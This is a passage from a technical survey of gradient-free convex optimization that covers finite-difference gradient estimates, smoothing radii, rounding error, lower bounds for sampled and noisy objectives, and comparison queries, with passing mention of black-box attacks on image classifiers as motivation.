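| Difference of two values, μ = ε/(2M√d) | R/(M(d + 4)√N) | 4(d + 4)²M²R²/ε² |

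For M = R = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, these come to about 10 million and 40 billion steps.

The extra d comes from the bound on the estimate's squared length. A convex function has a gradient almost everywhere, so with probability 1 none of the random points visited is at a kink. The slope along u is then ⟨g, u⟩, which is typically about as large as ‖g‖ even though u is about √d long. This gives a mean squared length of at most (d + 4)M², similar to the bound in the smooth case.

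When the estimate uses a difference of function values, f may have a kink between x and x + μu, so the proof cannot replace the difference with μ⟨g, u⟩. It uses only the Lipschitz condition, |f(x + μu) − f(x)| ≤ μM‖u‖. This condition allows f to be as steep as possible along every direction drawn, which makes the estimate up to √d times longer than is typical. The bound on the mean squared length becomes (d + 4)²M².

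The function M‖x‖ rises from the origin with slope M in every direction, and the estimate's mean squared length there is exactly d(d + 2)M². Nesterov concludes from this example that the bound on the estimate cannot be improved much. The example covers only one point, so it does not prove that a whole run needs d² steps. Shamir later removed the extra factor of d by using a symmetric difference.

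The abstract of the journal version states that the methods usually need at most d times more iterations than gradient methods, for both smooth and nonsmooth problems. For nonsmooth functions, the theorems above support this only if the method observes exact slopes along u. Nesterov and Spokoiny explain in a footnote that this is why they call their methods gradient-free and not derivative-free. A black box that returns only function values does not provide such a slope, but forward algorithmic differentiation can compute it from source code. In *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Dvurechensky, Gorbunov and Gasnikov (2020) note that this takes no more memory than computing the function value.

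In Nesterov's experiments, the method using differences of values usually did better than the one using exact slopes, despite its worse guarantee. On a nonsmooth test function with d = 256, reaching an accuracy of about 0.001 relative to MR took 698 blocks of d steps with differences of values and 54,615 with exact slopes. Exact slopes were faster only at low accuracy (4 blocks against 33 at a relative accuracy of 0.25). Nesterov could not explain the result and left it as an open question.

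### How small must μ be?

For a smooth function with L = R = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, μ can be at most 0.00012 in the basic method. The length of u is about √d ≈ 32, so the two points queried in each step are about 0.004 apart.

μ could be about 27 times larger if it only had to keep f_μ within ε/2 of f. The actual limit is stricter mainly because of the curvature term in the estimate's squared length.

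The accelerated method needs a smaller μ because its bound contains an error term that grows with the number of steps. In the same example, μ must be about 0.00002, which puts the two points about 0.0007 apart. In general, the accelerated method's μ is of order ε^(3/4)/(d·L^(3/4)·R^(1/2)), compared with √(ε/L)/d for the basic method. Strong convexity also lowers the basic method's upper limit on μ by a factor of √κ.

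In exact arithmetic there is no harm in making μ much smaller than these limits. A computer, however, rounds every value. If each value may be wrong by up to Δ, then a slope measured from two points a distance s apart may be wrong by up to

Ls/2 + 2Δ/s.

The first term comes from curvature and the second from rounding. Gasnikov and colleagues derive this bound in their 2022 survey for coordinate differences, and it also holds along any other direction. The bound is smallest at s = 2√(Δ/L). In double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, Δ is about 10⁻¹⁶ for values near 1, so the best distance is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ when L = 1. At smaller distances the rounding term is the larger of the two, and eventually the computer returns the same number for both points and the estimate is zero.

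Nesterov's choices are far above this limit in the example. In the experiments on the quadratic, the version using differences of values took practically the same number of steps as the version using exact slopes. The limit matters at high accuracy. For example, with κ = 100 and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the basic method's rule for strongly convex functions puts the two points only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

Gorbunov, Dvurechensky and Gasnikov (2018), in *An Accelerated Method for Derivative-Free Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, account for errors of this kind in the convergence bound of a later accelerated method. Their bound contains terms in Δ divided by the smoothing radius, so it eventually gets worse as the radius shrinks. These terms also grow with the number of steps.

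The 2022 survey by Gasnikov and colleagues describes a scheme that averages over a ball and allows a larger distance between points, of order √(ε/L). It tolerates value errors up to the order of ε^(3/2)/(R√(dL)). Solving this for ε gives a rough limit on the accuracy that the scheme can reach. The following figures are for d = 1,000, L = R = 1 and function values near 1, leaving out constants:

| How values are stored or reported | Largest rounding error Δ | Smallest ε, roughly |
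|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Single precision | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 |
| Rounded to four decimal places | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Half precision | 0.0005 | 0.06 |

So rounding matters little in double precision, but it can be the main obstacle when a program computes in half precision or a service reports only a few decimal places.

Jongeneel, Yue and Kuhn (2021), in *Small errors in random zeroth-order optimization are imaginary*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked this problem. They avoid the subtraction by evaluating f at a point with a small imaginary part, x + iμu, where i is the square root of −1. For small μ, the imaginary part of the result is close to μ times the slope along u, so one evaluation is enough to estimate the slope, and μ can be extremely small. Their guarantees have the same order as Nesterov's, d·LR²/k for smooth convex functions. In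 their experiments, methods based on differences had errors 10 to 1,000 times as large after the same number of steps.

This method requires a function that locally equals its Taylor series and a program that accepts complex numbers. An image classifier behind a web service accepts only real pixel values, so an attacker must instead use the difference between the scores of two images that are far enough apart for the reported scores to differ.

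## Do functions with kinks cost more than smooth ones?

Kinks increase the number of queries needed for high accuracy, as they do for gradient methods, but they don't increase the factor of d. With M = L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, kinks raise the best guaranteed query counts by a factor of 1,000, both for gradient methods and for methods that use only function values.

Nesterov's guarantee for differences of values has an extra factor of d because the method compares the function's value at the current point with its value at a random nearby point. Comparing the values at two random points on opposite sides of the current point removes this factor.

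### What goes wrong at a kink

In this section u is a random direction of length 1, so the point x + μu lies exactly μ from x. The one-sided and symmetric estimates become

(d/μ)(f(x + μu) − f(x))u and (d/(2μ))(f(x + μu) − f(x − μu))u.

The factor d makes up for the shorter directions. Both estimates have the same mean, which is the gradient of f averaged over a ball of radius μ.

In Nesterov's example, f(x) = ‖x‖ at x = 0, the one-sided estimate is du, with squared length d². The symmetric estimate is 0 for every direction, which is correct because the origin is the minimizer.

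To see what happens in general, let a be the average of f over the sphere of radius μ around x. The mean squared length of the one-sided estimate is exactly

(d²/μ²) · [variance of f(x + μu) + (a − f(x))²].

The second term depends on the gap between the value of f at the centre and its average over the sphere. If f is L-smooth, this gap is at most Lμ²/2, so the term vanishes as μ shrinks. At a kink, the gap can be as large as Mμ no matter how small μ is, which makes the term d²M².

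The estimate becomes too long only where f rises steeply in most directions at once. This happens at the origin for f(x) = (|x₁| + … + |x_d|)/√d, where d creases meet and the estimate's mean squared length is about 0.64d². A single crease does not cause this, because most directions run almost parallel to it. For f(x) = |x₁| at the origin, the mean squared length is only d.

The problem extends beyond the kink. When the distance r from the origin is much larger than μ, the one-sided gradient estimate for ‖x‖ has a mean squared length of about d + d²μ²/(4r²). With d = 10,000, this is more than 2d anywhere within 50μ of the origin.

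### A second random perturbation

Duchi and colleagues solve the problem by moving the base point away from the kink. They first shift x to x + μ₁z₁, where z₁ is random, and then take a one-sided difference over a much shorter distance along an independent random direction z₂:

(f(x + μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂) − f(x + μ₁z₁))z₂/μ₂.

This still takes two queries. The directions can be Gaussian, in which case the shifted base point lies about μ₁√d from x.

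The shifted point could land near another kink, but a convex Lipschitz function can't have steep kinks everywhere. Duchi and colleagues prove that the norm is the worst case. Averaged over the random shift, the rise in f from the base point to its neighbour is at most Mμ₂²√d/(√2·μ₁), which is about μ₂/(√2·μ₁) times the rise that the Lipschitz condition alone would allow.

They bound the mean squared length of the estimate by a constant times

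dM² · (1 + log d + d√(μ₂/μ₁)).

If μ₂ is at most μ₁/d², the last term is at most 1, and the method needs on the order of **d·log d·M²R²/ε²** queries.

Duchi and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how to remove the logarithm. It comes from a step in their proof that treats all differences above a cut-off as if f were as steep as possible. Shamir later avoided this step for the symmetric estimate by adding up the contributions of differences of all sizes. The same technique removes the logarithm here too, so the logarithm comes from the proof rather than the method.

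A more practical drawback is that the two points get very close together. In the published schedule, μ₂ shrinks like R/(d²t²) at step t. For d = 1,000 and R = 1, the points are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart by step 100,000. Rounding in double precision can then change the measured slope by more than its typical size, but the guarantee for ε = 0.01 requires tens of millions of steps. Keeping both radii fixed at values suited to ε would avoid this.

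### Symmetric differences and concentration of measure

*An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2015) shows that the symmetric estimate needs no second perturbation. The proof relies on concentration of measure, the fact that a Lipschitz function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere.

On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√d. For d = 10,000, about 99.7% of the surface therefore lies within 0.03 of any given equator. If a region covers at least half the sphere, nearly every other point is within a few multiples of 1/√d of it. The region where f is at or below its median is one such region, so f can't be much above its median at nearly all other points. By the same argument, f is rarely far below its median. On a sphere of radius μ, f therefore mostly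 stays within a few multiples of Mμ/√d of its median, although the Lipschitz condition alone would allow differences of up to 2Mμ.

Shamir's lemma turns this into a bound on the estimate. Let h(u) = f(x + μu), and let a be its average over the sphere.

1. The function h changes by at most μM times the distance moved on the unit sphere. Concentration of measure then says that |h(u) − a| exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−c·d·t²/(μM)²), for some constant c.
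2. Integrating this probability over all t shows that the variance of h is at most of order μ²M²/d.
3. The symmetric difference is (h(u) − a) − (h(−u) − a). Since (p − q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q², and −u has the same distribution as u, its mean square is at most four times the variance of h.
4. Multiplying by d²/(4μ²) gives a mean squared length of at most d²/μ² times the variance, which is of order **dM²**.

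The value at the centre, f(x), never appears, so its distance from the average doesn't matter. The argument doesn't use convexity either.

Shamir leaves the constant unspecified, but the standard Poincaré inequality on the sphere bounds the variance of h by μ²M²/(d − 1), so the mean squared length is at most d²M²/(d − 1). For large d, this bound is almost exactly dM², the value for a linear function of slope M.

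The rest of the proof repeats the analysis of subgradient descent from the first section, with M² replaced by about dM². After k steps, the average error on the smoothed function is at most about √d·MR/√k. Smoothing over a ball of radius μ adds at most μM to the error, which is ε/2 when μ = ε/(2M). About 4dM²R²/ε² steps reduce the first error to ε/2, so the number of queries is of order **d·M²R²/ε²**.

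For d = 1,000, M = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 40 million steps, compared with the 40 billion in Nesterov's guarantee for one-sided differences. If μ is much smaller, the smoothing error becomes negligible and the number of steps falls to about 10 million, which matches Nesterov's guarantee for exact slopes.

A large μ helps when values are rounded. In this example the two points are 0.01 apart. If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places, the measured slope is off by at most 0.01, while the slope of a linear function with M = 1 along a random direction is typically about 0.03.

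The method must be able to query points slightly outside the feasible set. If it can't, Shamir suggests running it on a slightly smaller set. The method returns the average of the points it visits, so it never has to identify the best one. The guarantee also covers paired values. A lower bound by Duchi and colleagues shows the guarantee's order can't be improved in that case. Shamir's theorem extends to other norms, where the dimension factor can differ.

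### Coordinate differences can point uphill

For smooth functions, measuring the slope along every axis is a good alternative to random directions. At a kink it can fail completely. Consider

f(x) = max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃) − 0.4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

at the origin. Raising any one coordinate by s increases f by 0.6s, and lowering it by s increases f by 0.4s. One-sided coordinate differences therefore give a slope of 0.6 along each axis, and symmetric ones give 0.1. Both tell the method to lower all three coordinates, but lowering them all by s increases f by 1.2s. The way down is to raise all three, which reduces f by 0.2s. Making μ smaller doesn't help, because the slopes are the same at every scale.

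The random estimates get the direction right on average. The gradient of f averaged over a ball around the origin is about −0.11 in each coordinate, so the method raises all three. Coordinate differences also work if the method first shifts the base point at random, as Duchi and colleagues do. Each step then uses d + 1 queries and closely approximates a full subgradient of f at the shifted point, so the total number of queries is again of order d·M²R²/ε².

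### Fewer rounds with the same number of queries

Shamir's method evaluates one pair at a time, so its 10 million steps must run one after another. Gasnikov, Novitskii and colleagues developed the batching scheme mentioned in the first section in *The Power of First-Order Smooth Optimization for Black-Box Non-Smooth Problems* (2022). It runs most of the queries in parallel and increases their total by at most a logarithmic factor.

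Their scheme uses the fact that averaging f over a ball of radius μ makes it smooth. The averaged function has a gradient that changes by at most √d·M/μ times the distance moved. With μ = ε/(2M), the smoothness constant is L_μ = 2√d·M²/ε. Accelerated gradient descent on the averaged function then needs on the order of

√(L_μR²/ε), or **d^(1/4)·MR/ε**,

steps, provided its gradients are accurate enough.

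To make them accurate, the method averages a batch of m symmetric estimates at each step, which reduces the variance to at most 2dM²/m. Gradient noise of this size acts like an error of about dM²/(L_μ·m) in the method's local model of the function. Accelerated methods accumulate such errors, so over N steps the total is N times as large. Keeping it below ε requires m to be about N·dM²/(L_μ·ε), and the total number of pairs is

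N·m ≈ N²·dM²/(L_μ·ε).

Since N² is about L_μR²/ε, the smoothness constant L_μ cancels and the total is of order d·M²R²/ε². A small μ introduces strong curvature, which affects the number of rounds but not the total number of queries. Each batch contains about d^(3/4)·MR/ε pairs.

The table compares the orders of magnitude for d = 1,000, M = R = 1 and ε = 0.01. It omits constants throughout and logarithms in the last row.

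| Method | Pairs of queries | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Second random perturbation, as published | 69 million | 69 million |
| Symmetric differences, one pair at a time | 10 million | 10 million |
| Symmetric differences, accelerated in batches | 10 million | 560 |

The batched method needs fewer rounds than the 10,000 steps of ordinary subgradient descent, because each batch of about 18,000 pairs gives information about f over a whole ball and not just at one point. This advantage disappears at low accuracy. When ε is above about MR/d^(1/4), plain subgradient steps with batches of about d pairs need fewer rounds, on the order of M²R²/ε², for the same total. (The 2022 paper quotes a lower bound of min{d^(1/4)/ε, d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3)} rounds, which can't hold in this range for the same reason.)

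At high accuracy, another method needs only about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds when M = R = 1, or 215 in the example, but Gasnikov and colleagues note that it uses far more queries in total. They write in their 2026 survey that no one yet knows whether d^(1/4)·MR/ε rounds is optimal for the batched scheme.

### Choosing the step size without knowing M

The methods above use M and R to set the step size, and some also use them to set the smoothing radius or batch size. For a black box, M is usually unknown.

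In *A gradient estimator via L1-randomization for online zero-order optimization*, Akhavan, Pontil and colleagues (2022) instead set the step size from the lengths of earlier gradient estimates. Their symmetric estimator draws its perturbation from the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values that add up to 1. On a ball of radius 1, the average error after k steps is at most 11.9·M√(d/k) if M is known. If M is unknown, the bound has the same order but its constant rises to 110.6, so guaranteeing the same error takes about 86 times as many steps.

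*Adaptive two-points zero-order accelerated methods for stochastic convex optimization problems* (Dorn, Osmanov and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the accelerated batched scheme. The method needs only a bound D on the diameter of the feasible set and a limit on how far outside the set it may query, not M or L. It estimates the gradient again after each move and shortens later steps if the gradient has changed a lot relative to the distance moved. It chooses the smoothing radius by comparing averages of f at two radii, one twice the other, which shows how much smoothing distorts f.

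After N updates and T pairs of queries with exact values, the error is at most of order

√d·MD/√T + min{LD²/N², d^(1/4)·MD/N},

leaving out logarithms and a term that depends on the query limit. The second part adjusts to the function automatically: it follows the faster 1/N² rate if f is smooth, and the 1/N rate if f has kinks. Each update takes three sequential rounds if the user fixes the batch sizes in advance, or five if the method chooses them.

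The bound contains D where the tuned scheme's bound has R, so a loose bound on the diameter can greatly increase the number of queries the guarantee requires. If D is ten times R, that number is about 100 times as large. Dorn and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need D and sets its search region from an initial batch. Its guarantee includes an extra error that may not vanish as the number of queries grows, unless the user adjusts the starting parameters to the query budget.

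## Is the factor of d unavoidable when the objective is sampled at random?

The factor of d is unavoidable in the worst case. When each pair of function values comes from a fresh random sample, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of d·G²R²/ε² pairs, where G bounds the typical size of a sampled gradient. Duchi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A method that receives the whole gradient for each sample needs only about G²R²/ε² samples.

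### Two values from each sample

This section uses the paired-value setting from the first section, in which the method minimizes an average f(x) = E[F(x; ξ)] using the values F(x; ξ) and F(y; ξ) for the same sample ξ. Each step draws a new, independent sample. The method is not given ξ and cannot query the same sample again at a later step.

For example, a shop might use a simulation to choose stock levels for d products. Here x lists the stock levels, ξ is a randomly generated year of orders, and F(x; ξ) is the cost in that year. Each step simulates two sets of stock levels on the same year of orders.

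Using the same year for both costs removes any error that shifts them equally, such as a rise in rent, but not errors that change the slope. In a rainy year, extra umbrellas may lower the cost even if they raise it on average. The difference between the two values therefore gives the slope for that year, which may differ from the average slope.

The constant G satisfies E‖∇F(x; ξ)‖² ≤ G² at every x. The left side equals ‖∇f(x)‖² plus the variance of the sampled gradient, so G can be much larger than the steepest slope of f.

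### The upper bound

For smooth functions, Duchi and colleagues use the two-point method with a new sample at each step, drawing directions uniformly from the sphere of radius √d. Their guarantee requires each sampled function to be convex and smooth.

For any one sample, the estimate's mean squared length is again d times the squared length of the sampled gradient when μ is practically zero. Averaging over samples gives at most dG², and the estimate's mean is still ∇f(x). The analysis of subgradient descent therefore applies with M² replaced by dG². With the step size η = R/(G√(dk)), the average error after k steps is at most

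**RG√d/√k.**

Duchi and colleagues shrink the step size during the run so that the user doesn't have to fix k in advance. This doubles the main term. Choosing a step size that is wrong by a factor of 3 multiplies the main term by at most 3.

The smoothness constant L does not appear in the main term because it affects only the error from using a positive μ. With the published choice of μ, the extra terms are of order RG√d·log(k)/k, which soon becomes negligible as k grows.

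An earlier guarantee was worse by a factor of √d. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback* (2010), Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao studied a game in which an opponent picks a new convex loss function each round and the player may evaluate it at several points. With a well-chosen step size, their result for two points corresponds to an error of order dRG/√k. Their method uses the same symmetric estimate that Shamir analysed later, but they bounded the estimate's length by dG, the most that the Lipschitz condition allows. Its typical length is at most about √d·G, so the method achieves the √d rate with longer steps.

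### The lower bound

Duchi and colleagues prove that every method has an expected error of at least

**(RG/24) · min{√(d/k), 1}**

for some distribution of convex functions that satisfies the bound G. The feasible set is a ball of radius R. The method may choose its points at random and may take all earlier values into account.

For k ≥ d, this lower bound is the upper bound divided by 24, so the corresponding bounds on the number of pairs differ by a factor of 576. With d = 10,000 and G = R = 1, the best possible method needs between about 174,000 and 100 million pairs to reach an error of ε = 0.01. With fewer than d pairs, no method can guarantee an error below RG/24.

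The proof uses only linear functions. Flip a coin for each coordinate to choose d hidden signs v₁, …, v_d, each +1 or −1. Every sample is a vector ξ with coordinates

ξⱼ = δvⱼ + noise,

where δ is a small positive number and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent for every coordinate and every sample. The sampled loss is F(x; ξ) = ⟨x, ξ⟩, so its gradient is ξ and the average loss is f(x) = δ⟨x, v⟩.

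Minimizing f amounts to guessing the signs. The minimizer in the ball is −Rv/√d, where f equals −δR√d. (The paper prints the exponent of d with the wrong sign here.) Now suppose the method returns a point with the wrong sign in i coordinates. Those coordinates contribute at least zero to f, and the other d − i can lower it to −δR√(d − i) at best. The error is therefore at least

δR(√d − √(d − i)) ≥ i · δR/(2√d),

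so each wrong sign adds at least δR/(2√d) to the guaranteed error.

The two values ⟨x, ξ⟩ and ⟨y, ξ⟩ determine the projection of the d-dimensional vector ξ onto the plane through x, y and the origin. The component of ξ perpendicular to this plane affects neither value, so the pair can reveal information about the signs only through this two-dimensional projection.

If x lies along the first axis and y along the second, the pair gives one noisy reading each of v₁ and v₂. In each reading the signal has size δ and the noise has size σ, so we can measure the evidence by δ²/σ². If x and y mix many coordinates, the pair gives a little evidence about each of them. The evidence about sign j is then pⱼδ²/σ², where pⱼ is the squared length of the shadow that the j-th unit axis casts on the plane. As in the earlier calculation for several random directions, these squared lengths add up to the dimension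 of the space they fall on:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = 2.

A pair therefore provides exactly two readings' worth of evidence, however cleverly the method places its points.

After k pairs, the total evidence about all d signs is 2kδ²/σ², or 2kδ²/(dσ²) per sign on average. A standard inequality for telling two distributions apart shows that, with evidence e about a sign, any guess is wrong with probability at least ½(1 − √e). Spreading the evidence evenly gives the lowest total for this bound, so the expected share of wrong signs is at least

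½(1 − √(2kδ²/(dσ²))).

It remains to choose δ and σ. The mean squared length of ξ is d(δ² + σ²), which must not exceed G². For k ≥ d, Duchi and colleagues take σ² = 8G²/(9d) and δ² = G²/(9k). The square root above is then ½, so at least a quarter of the signs are wrong on average. The expected error is at least

(d/4) · δR/(2√d) = δR√d/8 = RG√d/(24√k).

This is an average over the coin flips, so at least one choice of signs gives an error at least this large. For k < d, applying the same argument to only k of the coordinates gives RG/24.

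With d = 10,000, k = 1 million and G = R = 1, δ is about 0.00033 and σ about 0.0094, so the noise in one reading is 28 times the signal. The two million values provide 200 readings per sign. Averaging them leaves noise twice as large as the signal, and a guess based on the average is wrong about 31% of the time. A full gradient would give all 10,000 coordinates of each sample, or a million readings per sign. The averaged noise would then be 35 times smaller than the signal, and practically every guess would be right. The factor of d in the number of samples arises because each sample provides two readings instead of d.

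The hard functions are linear, so they have no curvature. Assuming smoothness therefore cannot improve the order of the bound, although it can when function values are exact. Shamir's guarantee shows that the order is no worse for nonsmooth functions.

### The error in the first proof

Duchi and the same three coauthors had published this lower bound in 2012, in *Finite Sample Convergence Rates of Zero-Order Stochastic Optimization Methods*, with a different proof. They replaced that proof in the 2015 journal version and noted that the new one corrects errors in the conference paper. They did not identify the errors, but at least one step of the 2012 proof fails for methods that choose queries based on earlier observations.

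That proof takes the slope from exponentially many candidates spread evenly over a sphere and bounds how much each pair reveals about which one it is. The bound assumes that the remaining candidates are still spread evenly in all directions when the method chooses its next two points. This is true if the method fixes all its points in advance. But if an adaptive method has narrowed the candidates to two, all the remaining uncertainty lies along the line between them, and in high dimension a query in that direction can reveal far more than the bound allows.

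The newer proof avoids this problem by considering one sign at a time, with the others held fixed. The squared lengths of the unit coordinate vectors' projections onto any plane sum to 2, even if the method chooses the plane based on all earlier values. The newer proof gives the same rate and also supplies the explicit constant.

### More than two values per sample

If the method can evaluate each sampled function at m points, with m at most d, each sample gives m function values instead of 2, and the projection they reveal has up to m dimensions. The lower bound becomes RG√d/(20√(mk)) for k ≥ d.

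The matching method averages estimates along m random directions, which gives an error of at most RG√(1 + (d − 1)/m)/√k for vanishing μ. For m up to about d, both bounds are therefore of order

**RG√(d/m)/√k.**

The penalty disappears as m approaches d because the values then determine the whole sampled gradient. In the linear example, d values at independent points determine ξ, and further values add nothing. For any smooth sampled function, coordinate differences recover the gradient from d + 1 values, which reduces the error to the order of RG/√k. Agarwal and colleagues had already found that, for smooth losses, the guarantees with d + 1 values per round match those with fully visible loss functions.

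Each sample requires one function value at the current point and one for each direction. The number of samples falls as m grows, but the total number of function values does not fall below the order of d·G²R²/ε². The table gives the guaranteed numbers of samples and function values for d = 1,000, G = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, with μ practically zero.

| Directions per sample | Samples | Total values |
|---|---|---|
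| 1 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 32, averaged | 322,000 | 10.6 million |
| 1,000, averaged | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000, averaged | 11,000 | 110 million |
| All 1,000 coordinate axes | 10,000 | 10 million |

Measuring many directions per sample helps a lot if samples are scarce, for instance if each one is a real year of orders from the shop's records. If the main constraint is the number of simulation runs, it saves at most about half of them.

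Lin, Song and Xu (2025), in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, find that with a fixed query budget, a method that averages its estimates should use one direction per step, while a method that projects the gradient onto the span of its directions should use all d when the function is sampled at random. Their experiments on a sampled logistic regression problem with d = 1,000 support this. However, their analysis counts one query per direction and leaves out the function value at the current point, which the method must compute again for every new sample. Including it reverses the advice for averaging. In the table, using 32 directions per step takes about half as many function values as using one.

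The choice between averaging and projection matters little when d is much larger than the number of directions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters using 1, 10 or 100 directions per step. Averaging and an approximate form of projection gave almost indistinguishable results.

### A fixed distribution or a fixed function

The lower bound uses a different distribution for each budget, since δ = G/(3√k) shrinks as k grows. On any one of them, the error eventually falls faster than 1/√k. In the example with d = 10,000, suppose the method reads the coordinates two at a time and moves opposite to their averages. Its error is about 0.018 after one million pairs and about 0.0006 after 100 million pairs on the same distribution. That is 28 times smaller, whereas a rate of 1/√k would make it only 10 times smaller. The theorem rules out a better guarantee over all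 distributions, but a particular shop's simulation may be much easier.

The theorem by itself also does not bound the number of queries needed to minimize one fixed function with exact values. If σ is zero in the construction, every sample is the same vector δv, and d values are enough to find the minimizer exactly. The proof's bound on the evidence, 2kδ²/σ², grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the proof no longer gives a useful lower bound on the number of queries.

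The upper bound does apply to a fixed function, which is the special case where every sample is the same function and G equals its Lipschitz constant M. The attacker from the first section has a fixed objective, though not a convex one. The objective is sampled if the attacker instead wants a single pattern that fools the classifier on most photographs, and tries two patterns on each new photograph.

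## What happens when every function value has its own noise?

When the errors are independent, the number of queries grows as d² instead of d. For smooth, strongly convex functions, the best possible method needs on the order of d²σ²/ε² queries, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one value. Subtracting two values no longer cancels the noise, so the method can't measure slopes over very short distances. An attacker faces the same problem when a classifier randomizes its scores.

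### Why μ has to stay large

The symmetric estimate of the gradient g is (d/(2μ))(f(x + μu) − f(x − μu))u, where u is a random direction of length 1. If each function value has an independent error with variance σ², the difference has error variance 2σ². This adds d²σ²/(2μ²) to the estimate's mean squared length, while the gradient contributes about d‖g‖². For d = 10,000, ‖g‖ = 1, σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the noise contributes 5 billion and the gradient about 10,000.

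A larger μ reduces the noise but introduces bias. If f is L-smooth, the estimate's mean can differ from the gradient at x by up to Lμ.

Suppose f is also α-strongly convex, and let b bound the bias and V the estimate's mean squared length. With suitable shrinking steps, the error after k steps is at most about b²/α + 4V/(αk). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove this for α = 1, and rescaling f gives the general case. Setting b = Lμ and keeping only the noise in V gives

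error ≤ L²μ²/α + 2d²σ²/(αμ²k).

The bias term grows with μ and the noise term shrinks. They are equal at μ² = √2·dσ/(L√k), where their sum is 2√2·Ldσ/(α√k). Reaching error ε therefore takes about

**8L²d²σ²/(α²ε²)**

steps of two queries each. With d = 1,000, L = α = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 80 billion steps, with μ at about 0.07.

One factor of d arises because there are d slopes to measure, and the other because their errors add up. To keep the error of the whole gradient below some level a, the method must measure each slope to within about a/√d, which takes d times as many repetitions as measuring it to within a. Paired values avoid the second factor because the noise in the whole sampled gradient then has a typical size of at most G, so the noise in each slope is only about G/√d.

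### Lower bounds for single values

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved that the worst-case error after k noisy function values is at least of order σ√(d/k), even for smooth, strongly convex functions. Reaching error ε therefore takes at least on the order of dσ²/ε² queries. Methods that observe noisy gradients of such functions need only on the order of 1/ε steps, so finite differences can't match them, even in low dimension.

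Shamir's *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) raised the lower bound on the error to order d/√k, which corresponds to d²/ε² queries. Shamir also described this order as attainable, but the upper bound cited there doesn't cover random noise of this kind, as *Gradient-free optimization of highly smooth functions* (Akhavan, Chzhen and colleagues, 2024) points out. A complete proof that it is attainable appeared in 2020. The 2024 paper shows that the best possible error has order d/(α√k) when L and σ are fixed, so the calculation above has the right dependence on d, k and α.

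Duchi and colleagues extend Shamir's technique to functions with kinks, using sums of absolute values. For convex functions on a ball of radius R, the expected error after k single values is at least

¼ · min{dσ/√k, GR}

in the worst case. With d = 10,000, σ = G = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, any method needs at least 62.5 billion values. If it could evaluate each sample twice, 100 million pairs would be enough.

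Linear losses don't show this jump if all the noise comes from the sampled slope. In the previous section's hard example, F(x; ξ) = ⟨x, ξ⟩, one value provides one reading of the hidden signs and a pair provides two, so the total number of values needed is about the same. Duchi and colleagues give a rate of √(d/k), up to logarithms, for single values of linear losses on a ball. The noise is mild in this case because the randomness in the slope, if spread evenly over d coordinates, changes a value at distance R by only about GR/√d. If every value instead carried an added error of fixed size σ, the same hidden-sign argument would give a lower bound of order d²σ²/ε² for linear functions too.

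For quadratic functions, the number of queries still grows as d², but its dependence on ε improves. The symmetric difference gives the exact slope of a quadratic at any distance, so it has no bias and μ doesn't have to shrink. Shamir proves that the best possible error is of order d²/k, so reaching error ε takes on the order of d²/ε queries. This assumes that the method can query points at some fixed distance around the minimizer. Jamieson and colleagues also use quadratics for their lower bound, but they confine the queries to a box that shrinks as k grows, which rules out differences over long distances. Shamir also lets the noise grow with distance from the origin. Otherwise, a method could query so far away that the noise would be negligible compared with the function values.

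The faster rate is available only if querying points with high function values carries no penalty. A bakery that sells every test batch, for example, loses money on each bad recipe. The relevant measure is then the regret, which is the average gap between the function values at the queried points and the minimum. Shamir shows that the best possible regret is of order d/√k even for quadratics.

### When only comparisons are available

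An optician fitting lenses asks whether one lens is better than another, not for a score. Jamieson and colleagues model such a comparison as correct with probability at least ½ + c·|f(x) − f(y)|^r, up to a cap of at most 1. The exponent r describes how quickly the answers become unreliable as the two values get closer. If the answer comes from comparing two values with Gaussian noise, r = 1.

For smooth, strongly convex functions, they prove that the error after k comparisons is at least of order (d/k)^(1/(2r)). With r = 1 this is √(d/k), the same as their bound for values. They also give a method that uses only comparisons and minimizes along one coordinate axis at a time. For r = 1 its error is of order √(d³/k), up to logarithmic factors, so it needs on the order of d³/ε² comparisons to reach error ε. Knowing only which value is lower therefore doesn't worsen the dependence on ε.

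The dependence on d is less clear. Two noisy function values are enough to simulate one of these comparisons, so Shamir's lower bound of d²/ε² also applies to comparisons with Gaussian noise. The coordinate method's query cost is a factor of d above that bound.

If the answers are right with a fixed probability above ½, however close the two values are, the error falls much faster. The best possible error lies between exp(−c₁k/d) and about exp(−c₂√(k/d)), for some constants c₁ and c₂.

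### What extra smoothness buys

A smoother function allows a larger μ for the same bias. Let q be the largest integer below β. A function is **smooth of order β** if its derivatives of order q change by at most L_β‖x − y‖^(β−q) between x and y. Order 2 is ordinary smoothness, and order 3 means the curvature changes at most in proportion to the distance moved.

Combining slopes measured over different distances makes use of this. Let D(μ) be the symmetric slope at distance μ along a line. For the function s + s³ at s = 0, the true slope is 1, but D(0.1) = 1.01 and D(0.05) = 1.0025. The combination

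(4/3)·D(0.05) − (1/3)·D(0.1)

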